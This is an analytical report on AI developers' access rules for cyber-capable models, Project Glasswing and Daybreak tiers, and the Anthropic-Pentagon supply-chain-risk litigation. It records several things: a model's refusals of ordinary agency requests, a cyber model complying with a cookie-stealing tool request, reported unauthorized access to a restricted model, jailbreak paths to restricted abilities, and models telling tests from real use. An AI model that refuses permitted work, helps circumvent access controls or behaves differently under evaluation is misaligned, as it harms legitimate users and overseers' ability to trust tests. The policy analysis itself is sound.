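Some critics see the rule as guilt by nationality. A Chinese-owned logistics firm in Rotterdam may never have dealt with an army or a spy, but a clean record doesn't help it, because Anthropic refuses it over what the Chinese state could make it do. Anthropic writes that the legal pressure exists whatever the "personal preferences" of the people at the company. This is a fair defence against the charge of prejudice, since the rule ignores employees' nationality and would treat an American-run subsidiary of a Chinese group the same way, but it is a poor answer to a firm that has done nothing wrong.

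The American government treats its own suppliers more flexibly, sometimes letting a foreign-owned company do classified work if it accepts safeguards such as a board of approved American citizens who keep the owner away from sensitive matters. An AI developer could similarly accept a subsidiary like Volvo if it had an independent board, separate computer systems and outside audits. The arrangement would be expensive, so it would suit a carmaker better than a small trading company, and no developer should offer it for its most dangerous models.

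Others object that refusing customers gives up influence over them. Chinese companies that build on Claude depend on an American supplier, which can see their requests and cut them off in a crisis. If they switch to DeepSeek or Qwen, the supplier loses both abilities. This objection is strongest for ordinary commercial use and weaker for an AI developer such as Moonshot, which would keep anything it had learned from Claude before being cut off.

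American restrictions may also help Chinese AI companies find customers. Lo (2026) argues in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* that cutting off non-Americans advertises China's open models to the rest of the world. He was writing about the June nationality limits, which affected customers in every foreign country. Anthropic's ownership rule affects far fewer companies, and most of them already had reasons to buy Chinese AI. A French bank with French owners has little reason to worry about the rule, although it may wonder which countries Anthropic will stop serving next.

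The effect is harder to dismiss inside China. TRT World says that the absence of American products spurred the growth of Chinese models, and every company that Anthropic refuses is a potential customer for Alibaba. But a barred company loses a tool that would have made its programmers faster. If the reports about Ant and ByteDance are true, two groups with their own AI models went to some trouble to keep using Claude. That is evidence that companies can get around the rule. It also suggests that Chinese models were not yet a full substitute, so better enforcement would deny these groups something they value.

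On balance, the ownership test is justified for AI developers and for groups that work with the Chinese armed forces, because the possible harm is large and wrongly refusing a customer does that customer little harm by comparison. The case for applying the test to a Chinese-owned carmaker or shipping firm is much weaker and depends almost entirely on what the state might one day demand.

### Who may own the developer

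If ownership gives a foreign state power over a customer, it might also give a foreign state power over the developer. Leading American AI companies have taken money from Gulf governments. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in the $13 billion funding round that Anthropic announced in the same week as its ownership rule.

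The investments don't break that rule, since it concerns customers, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are on Anthropic's list of supported countries. But the investments fit badly with the reasoning behind the rule, because a fund that belongs to an absolute monarchy has to do what the monarch wants. In a message to staff that became public in July 2025, Dario Amodei conceded that taking Gulf money would probably enrich dictators, but argued that the company would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without it.

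Even a very large investment can buy only a small stake in an AI company. Anthropic raised $65 billion in 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, so all the investors in that round together bought less than 7 per cent of the company. Someone who put in $5 billion would own about 0.5 per cent, far too little to choose a director or demand a copy of the weights. The more realistic danger is that a company that expects to need another $5 billion next year will avoid offending the fund that might provide it, and a test based on percentage ownership doesn't measure that influence.

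The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body that the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign investments. It can examine any deal that would give a foreign investor control of an American business. For companies that work with sensitive technology, it can also examine a smaller stake if the investor gets a board seat, access to confidential technical information or a say in important decisions. The committee can demand safeguards, and the president can block or undo a deal.

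The committee's approach is closer to Anthropic's control clause than to the 50 per cent rules, because the committee considers what the shares let their owner do. It would take an interest in a 10 per cent stake with special voting rights, but a 0.5 per cent stake with no rights would generally fall outside its powers, even if the investor were a foreign government. This is sensible for most industries, but it does not address the problem of a developer that depends on one government's future goodwill. A Gulf state may also gain more leverage by hosting the data centres that run a model than by owning shares, since the weights may then be on its territory.

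China has become stricter about foreign money in its own AI companies. According to a column in Business Standard, China thwarted Meta's $2 billion bid for the start-up Manus and ordered Moonshot to get approval before accepting foreign venture capital. The column also cites a Reuters report that officials want to limit who can invest in related start-ups. US Treasury rules in force since January 2025 also bar American investors from funding some advanced or military Chinese AI projects.

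Manus was founded in China and had moved its headquarters to Singapore before Meta tried to buy it. If Beijing could still stop the sale, Anthropic is right that a company does not escape the Chinese state simply by moving. Anthropic's 50 per cent test handles companies that have moved worst. But the power to stop a sale is different from the power to order a company to spy, and the Manus case doesn't show that China would or could order spying.

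Business Standard's columnist notes that past trade barriers justified by security often turned out to be mercantilism, but he thinks it is too soon to assume that such restrictions protect domestic industry rather than security. China had been using cheap models to extend its economic power, so restricting them would reduce its influence, which suggests to him that its security worries may be real. The Moonshot order is consistent with either motive, because an approval requirement lets officials keep out an American fund they distrust or steer a profitable stake to a Chinese one.

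An American developer that asks its customers who controls them could also publish the name of each of its own state-linked investors, the size of the stake and any rights to board seats or technical information. Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US securities regulator, a step towards selling shares to the public. Once its shares trade on an exchange, it can no longer choose each new shareholder, so its protection will depend on what rights come with the shares.

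## Releasing a dangerous capability to selected users only

Restricted release means giving a model, or its least restricted version, only to selected users. A developer can use it to serve customers who pass the same checks on country and ownership but need different versions of a model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI did it with the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra in September.

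### The procedure

A restricted release takes six steps:

1. Separate the dangerous ability from the general product.
2. Define who qualifies, by the work they do and the harm they could prevent.
3. Verify who the applicants are and that they have authority to do that work.
4. Set conditions, such as which systems they may attack and how they must protect their accounts.
5. Monitor use and remove anyone who breaks the conditions.
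6. State what has to happen before more people get access.

Unless a company says what conditions must be met before it widens access, outsiders can't tell whether it is admitting more users because the danger has fallen or because it wants more customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given vague conditions that outsiders can't measure. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would widen access to Astra's full cyber abilities once it was confident the model had "the right calibration". Anthropic said in June that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need "highly robust safeguards".

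### Project Glasswing and the split between Mythos and Fable

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could search their own and open-source code for flaws. It offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

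On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic made the choice after working for several weeks with its partners, software maintainers and the US government. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before joining, but the announcement doesn't list those requirements.

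The announcement doesn't name any of the countries either. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reports that the same newspaper listed fourteen countries, relying on one unnamed person. Eight are in Europe, and the others are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. The new organisations are located in these countries, so the list doesn't show that each government got the model.

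Anthropic wrote on 2 June that no developer, to its knowledge, yet had safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to the organisations already using Mythos Preview. When a request touches on high-risk cyber or biological work, Fable 5 passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) quotes Dianne Penn, an Anthropic manager, as saying that the company was being deliberately conservative and would divert some legitimate security work too.

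This partly explains how Anthropic could change course in a week. It had said that safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, but for Fable 5 it accepted less precise ones. Anthropic has kept pairing Mythos and Fable models since, up to Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 in November, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026).

In August Anthropic began letting customers of its Claude Security product use Mythos 5 without prompting it directly. A customer submits code and receives a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only specific outputs. This is true for requests for attack code, but a list of flaws is also useful to an intruder, so the safeguard also depends on making sure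 that customers submit only code they own.

### OpenAI's Daybreak and the limits on Astra

By June 2026 OpenAI was vetting security researchers and giving those it approved a less guarded version of GPT-5.5. That month it made this access part of Daybreak, a set of security tools and programmes. In August it divided the approved users into two tiers, as described in its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue removed the external filters that block cyber requests. Daybreak Red gave access to models that OpenAI had trained for security work and to refuse less often.

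OpenAI compared the tiers on requests for advanced attack work, such as getting past a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5 per cent of them with its filters on and 2.0 per cent with the filters removed for Blue users. The difference was small because the model's trained refusals remained. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model for Red users, completed 95.0 per cent.

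The 95 per cent figure measures willingness to comply more than skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but Sol did better on a harder exploit test under the standard limits and on a test of finding and reporting flaws. Someone who got Sol to stop refusing would therefore have much of the capability OpenAI reserves for Red users.

In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user asks for a program that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Cookies keep people logged in to websites, so a thief could use them to take over accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while the other models refused. The request contains no evidence that the user has permission, so in this tier most of the protection comes from checking who the user is.

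The public version of Astra reviews code for security faults but blocks the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. At first OpenAI gave the full cyber functions only to a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune reports that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them, so we don't know whether any allied government was in the group.

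### Who qualifies now

Both companies now let users apply for access instead of inviting them. The table combines the rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company reorganised on 6 October, with those on OpenAI's help page in late November.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it is for | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | No default limit on users |
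| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks and exploit development | 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, such as power grids | The highest-risk testing | 25 users; the US government takes part in the review |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies, governments | Responding to attacks, studying malware, checking repairs | Usually standard safeguards on Astra |
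| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing and research | The newest cyber model needs separate approval |

Anthropic's three access tiers all include Mythos models, but with different safeguards. Members of Project Glasswing moved into the top tier. Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and attacks that cause physical damage.

Individuals applying to Anthropic for access show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give a business registration number. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic normally keeps records of what approved users do so it can look for misuse.

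These checks would have made the GTG-1002 operation harder, because claiming to work for a security firm is no longer enough to get into the higher tiers. The operators could still have taken over a real firm's account. Anthropic therefore requires applicants to replace API keys, the codes that give software access to an account, at least every seven days. But applicants only have to attest that they have these protections, so a careless firm could attest to protections it doesn't maintain.

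### Does a head start get flaws repaired?

Early access is meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have a model that can find them. This works only if the defenders' model finds the same flaws that the attackers' model will, and the owners of the affected systems install the repairs in time.

There is good evidence that the models find real flaws. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers have fixed both. For many flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. Attackers can't work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic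 releases the description, outsiders can compare the two to check that Anthropic had found the flaw by the date it published the hash.

There is much less evidence of repairs. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, but the announcement doesn't include how many they had fixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had found and patched 271 with Mythos Preview. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, and others in a database and a mobile system. It said it was working with partners to disclose and repair them, but the only completed repair it described was Google's fix for a flaw in Chrome. Neither company's announcements include how long repairs took, so we can't test the main claim directly.

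Anthropic says that the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws. If the partners found the 10,000 flaws in the eight weeks after launch, they found about 1,250 a week. If maintainers repaired a hypothetical 500 a week, 19,500 flaws would still be open after 26 weeks at those rates. Doubling the rate of discovery would add to that backlog, but doubling the rate of repair would cut it to 6,500.

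That is a reason to spend more on maintainers. At launch, Anthropic offered 25 times as much in free use of its model as in donations. The free use can help, since the model also writes repairs, but a volunteer still has to read each one and decide whether it is safe to install. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source software, announced in August, focuses more on repairs but is also given out as credits.

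Releasing a repair also alerts attackers, who can compare the old program with the new one, work out what changed and attack anyone who hasn't updated. Firefox normally updates itself, so Mozilla's 271 repairs reached most users quickly, but a water company may have to wait months before it can stop a pump to update the software that controls it.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos Preview's April result on one test, so the time Glasswing gave defenders depended partly on OpenAI's vetting.

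### A reported leak on the first day

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026) explains that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined his access with leaked information about Anthropic's habits and guessed where the model was.

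Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating the reported access but did not confirm that it had occurred. It told PYMNTS it had found no evidence of activity beyond its outside vendors or of any effect on its own systems (*Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*). The demonstration makes Bloomberg's account credible, but no breach has been confirmed. Bloomberg also reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

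If the account is right, the most worrying detail is that the group still had access two weeks later. Some leaks are hard to prevent, but a provider that monitors a few dozen organisations should notice strangers using its most restricted model. Warning signs would include an account connecting from unfamiliar places, or a vendor's account doing work unrelated to the vendor's contract.

David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If each authorised person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 71 per cent with 50 organisations of 25 users each, and over 99 per cent with 200 organisations of that size. Lindner also said that if a chat group could get in, China already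 had. A capable spy service would certainly try, but he offered no evidence that one had succeeded.

An attacker can also target the safeguards on the public model instead of seeking access to the restricted one. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a summary of a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, reports that a disagreement over a possible jailbreak led to the June directive that shut down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two are the same underlying model, so anyone who fully defeated Fable 5's safeguards would have gained the restricted abilities without passing an identity check.

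### Honest users who can't get in

Restrictions also keep out people who would have used the model for legitimate purposes. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Approved users can have similar problems. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier model for approved users, completed only 57.3 per cent of OpenAI's advanced requests, and researchers complained. Anthropic warns that its approved users may still find permitted work blocked.

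Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, although Red Team applications are taking longer because of high demand. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. These waits are reasonable for planned work but too long for a company under attack, as Hugging Face was when it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Companies that may need access should therefore apply before an attack happens.

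Even a small testing firm without well-known accreditations can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and can show one recent piece of client work. Cost may be a bigger obstacle than these requirements. In April, Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview, once the free credits ended, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, a task using 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500.

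Poorer countries have had less access. The fourteen countries the *Financial Times* names include none in Africa or Latin America, though the list is incomplete. Anthropic doesn't serve Ethiopia or Mali, so a power company there presumably can't apply for any tier. The company still benefits when Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw in software it uses, but it gets no such help with software written only for its own grid.

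### Who decides which allies to protect

Governments normally decide which allies receive their most sensitive weapons and intelligence, but a private company, Anthropic, made much of the decision about who could use Mythos Preview. Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" and reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The companies also profit from the customers they admit. OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune.

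A company can reply that somebody had to choose quickly. Anthropic knew what its model could do before any ally did, and negotiations among twenty governments could have used up most of the head start. Its first partners also maintain software used worldwide, so their repairs protect people in countries Anthropic never considered. This defence is strong for the April choices but weaker for the June expansion, when Anthropic was choosing among power and water companies that serve particular countries.

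New Zealand has about 5 million inhabitants, so even an attack that shut down its whole power grid would affect far fewer than 100 million people. Anthropic said only that most partners reached that figure, and at least one organisation in New Zealand reportedly got access. Anthropic must therefore have accepted some organisations for other reasons, such as a foreign customer base or the severity of an attack, but it hasn't said what they were. A small ally that Anthropic left out can't tell whether it failed to meet a criterion or wasn't considered.

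The US government helps review the top tier, which answers some of this criticism. American agencies know more than Anthropic about who is attacking whom, and they answer to American voters, though not to voters in Sweden or Japan. If a Swedish grid operator needs the US government's goodwill to test its own systems with the best model, Sweden may reasonably worry about losing access during a trade dispute.

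RUSI describes the current standards as fragmented and ad hoc, and calls for shared industry-wide benchmarks. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be best placed to do such work. That body would be slower than a company, and its members might disagree about which countries count as allies. Without waiting for it, a company can publish its grounds for accepting or refusing governments, and tell any government it refuses which grounds applied.

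## Setting limits on use by the company's own government

An AI company that refuses a government loses a customer, but its own government can also change the law or tell other companies to stop buying from it. Governments have good reason to dislike depending on a supplier that can refuse them. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, has tested both positions in court.

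### How a usage policy applies to an army

AI companies' usage policies usually ban weapons work and covert surveillance. Under these terms, an army could use a model for payroll and translation but not for many military tasks, so developers negotiate exceptions. In June 2024, Anthropic announced exceptions that let selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence, but it kept its bans on designing weapons and on malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, its policy for the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

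When a contract allows only listed exceptions to the supplier's restrictions, the army has to ask about each new use. Under a clause allowing "all lawful purposes", the army may do anything the law does not forbid. In practice, the government's own lawyers decide first what the law forbids, often in secret. If the law later changes to allow more uses, the clause allows them too, without the supplier's consent.

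Refusals trained into a model work separately from the contract. Suppose an officer asks a model which of 40 vehicles in a drone video to attack. If only the contract forbids this, the model may answer, and the officer has broken the terms. A model trained to refuse such requests may decline even if the contract allows them. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude similarly refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

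### What a supplier can still change on a classified system

Pentagon staff use Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Once Anthropic has delivered the model, it can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the tool can't block anything. The company therefore has no technical way to enforce its usage policy there, and would probably learn of a breach only if someone told it.

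Anthropic influences a model before delivery, by deciding how to train it. It can also train a replacement or decline to supply one. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version before approving it. A supplier that wanted to do harm could try to train a model to fail in circumstances the testers hadn't thought of. Models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, so this worry is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

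OpenAI said it would keep more control under the Pentagon agreement it announced in February 2026. Its models would run in the cloud with its own safety software, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would be involved. In a leaked memo to Anthropic's employees, Dario Amodei called that software "safety theater". Anthropic was losing the Pentagon's business to OpenAI at the time, and outsiders can't inspect the system to see who is right.

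### Six companies' terms

Several developers used to promise stricter limits than they do now. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" by name until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on drone video for the Pentagon, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values.

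Most defence contracts are secret, so the table combines published policies with what companies and the press have disclosed about the agreements.

| Company | Published limits | Defence work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General bans, with negotiated exceptions for governments | Agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025; the Pentagon excluded it in March 2026 |
| OpenAI | No general military ban since January 2024 | Agreement worth up to $200 million in June 2025; a further one in February 2026 for classified systems |
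| Google | No promise to avoid weapons or surveillance since February 2025 | Agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025; its Gemini was the first model on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform |
| xAI | General rules against breaking the law or seriously harming people | Agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025; it reportedly accepted "all lawful use" for classified work in February 2026 |
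| Meta | Llama's licence bans military use, but since November 2024 Meta has exempted US agencies and their contractors | Agencies can run the published weights themselves |
| Microsoft | Opposes the use of its services for mass surveillance of civilians | Sells OpenAI's models and other software through government clouds |

These policies are becoming a less reliable guide to what the American military may do with AI. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic, unlike other developers, refused to accept that standard.

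OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" term but said that it had also secured limits. According to the contract excerpts it published, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This adds little to a promise to obey the law unless the contract also prevents the Pentagon from relaxing its own policy. OpenAI said the contract does this by holding the department to the rules in force at signing. If the full contract supports this, OpenAI secured a limit that "all lawful purposes" alone would not have provided.

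### How the dispute with Anthropic unfolded

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording from December until early March. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested on 4 December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but Michael later described the suggestion as a demand for a role in approving operations. A commander would understandably dislike having to call a company for an exception during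 a battle.

An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation in a remark to one of the Pentagon's software vendors. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

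On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

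On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then told all companies that do business with the military to end any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The next day Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." No deal followed, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. It filed in two courts because challenges under one of the statutes go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

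Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's actions in her case on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the D.C. Circuit judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with the military's AI supply during a war. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models in that war, with Iran, even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

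### Why two courts reached different results

The two statutes define a supply chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
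| Ruling | Judge Lin, 27 August: the designation was unlawful | D.C. Circuit, 25 September: the designation was lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority; yes, according to the dissent |

Judge Lin found that section 3252 concerns covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a company an adversary. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.

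Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memo said that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had publicly accused the company of arrogance. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. But Lin noted that the Pentagon had worked under the same two limits for two years without identifying Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and had given the company a top secret facility clearance.

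The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from future updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit still upheld the exclusion because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

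Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They held that a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks "manipulates" how the product works. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Steptoe reports that the majority relied on two pieces of evidence: Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's alleged claim that a possible operation would break its terms.

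That evidence seems weaker given Judge Lin's findings. She found that the refusals at the CDC came from the commercial model, not the one the Pentagon uses, and she found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation its executive asked about. But the majority asked only whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, and gave him the benefit of the doubt because the subject was national security.

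Judge Karen Henderson dissented and would have found that the Pentagon misused section 4713, which she read as requiring the same malicious intent as section 3252. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios.

The judges disagreed about whether "otherwise manipulate" covers every deliberate change to a product or only hostile ones. Read literally, an office rule against anyone who might "steal, fraudulently alter or otherwise handle" records would cover the filing clerk, unless "otherwise handle" is limited by the words before it. Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" should likewise take its meaning from "sabotage" and "maliciously" earlier in the sentence. The majority could reply that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs and wrote "any person" where the older law says "an adversary". But if every deliberate change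 to a product counts as manipulation, Congress hardly needed to mention sabotage, which is a good argument for the dissent. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words show what threats it had in mind.

The majority's reading could apply to other developers, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. Mondaq concludes that ordinary safety guardrails and contract limits can now count as manipulation if they risk denying the government a function. A company that has agreed to allow use for "all lawful purposes" could therefore still be excluded if its model refuses a lawful request.

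The two statutes are worded differently, which explains why one designation could fail and the other survive, and the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. The wording does not explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin found that Anthropic was punished for its public criticism, while the majority found that it was excluded because it refused a contract term. This may be because Lin was also reviewing the two social media orders, which insulted Anthropic and told all military contractors to boycott it, whereas the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion. Lin also relied partly on the Pentagon's failure to give Anthropic advance notice, which the D.C. Circuit considered a harmless error.

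Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to have either the same panel or the full court reconsider the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's objection that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, and the court had not announced a decision by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. However, three cases are limited evidence for a prediction, and full-court rehearings are rare.

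For now, the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic, but Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader measures. Civilian agencies can buy from Anthropic. A contractor can generally use Claude in unrelated commercial work, but not on a contract to which the Pentagon has applied the exclusion. Steptoe reports that by mid-October the Pentagon had not yet posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly.

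### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's case has four steps:

1. Elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the country uses force within the law.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision away from them.
3. If a model refuses during an operation, or its supplier objects, people could die.
4. The Pentagon should therefore buy only AI it can use for every lawful purpose, and keep other AI out of its supply chain.

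Few people dispute the first step. Amodei himself wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues for the second in the institute's response to Judge Lin's ruling, saying that a company can decline the government's business but cannot expect both to become embedded in military systems and to keep "a private veto" over lawful operations.

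Whether a company's restriction works as a veto depends on what other suppliers the government has. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from". If that is true, Anthropic could stop the Pentagon from using Claude for something but not from doing it with another supplier. A restriction comes much closer to a veto when one supplier is far ahead or when replacing it takes months. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it depended on Claude to some extent. But Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move to another supplier, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to exploit that dependence.

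The third step combines two dangers, contractual limits and unexpected refusals. A commander knows about a contractual limit in advance and can plan around it by using another system. An unexpected refusal is more dangerous, but it can come from any model, including one whose developer has agreed to all lawful uses. Removing the two clauses from Anthropic's contract would therefore not by itself have made Claude more predictable. The best protection is to test each model on realistic military tasks before relying on it.

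The argument supports choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do. It also gives some support to keeping Claude out of weapons that other companies build for the Pentagon. It does not support Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised that order.

The government's other conduct also weakens its claim that Anthropic is a security threat. Judge Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, began using Claude Mythos Preview in April. Michael has called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it can find and repair software flaws. That is a sensible reason to use the model, but a strange one if he really feared that Anthropic might poison its software.

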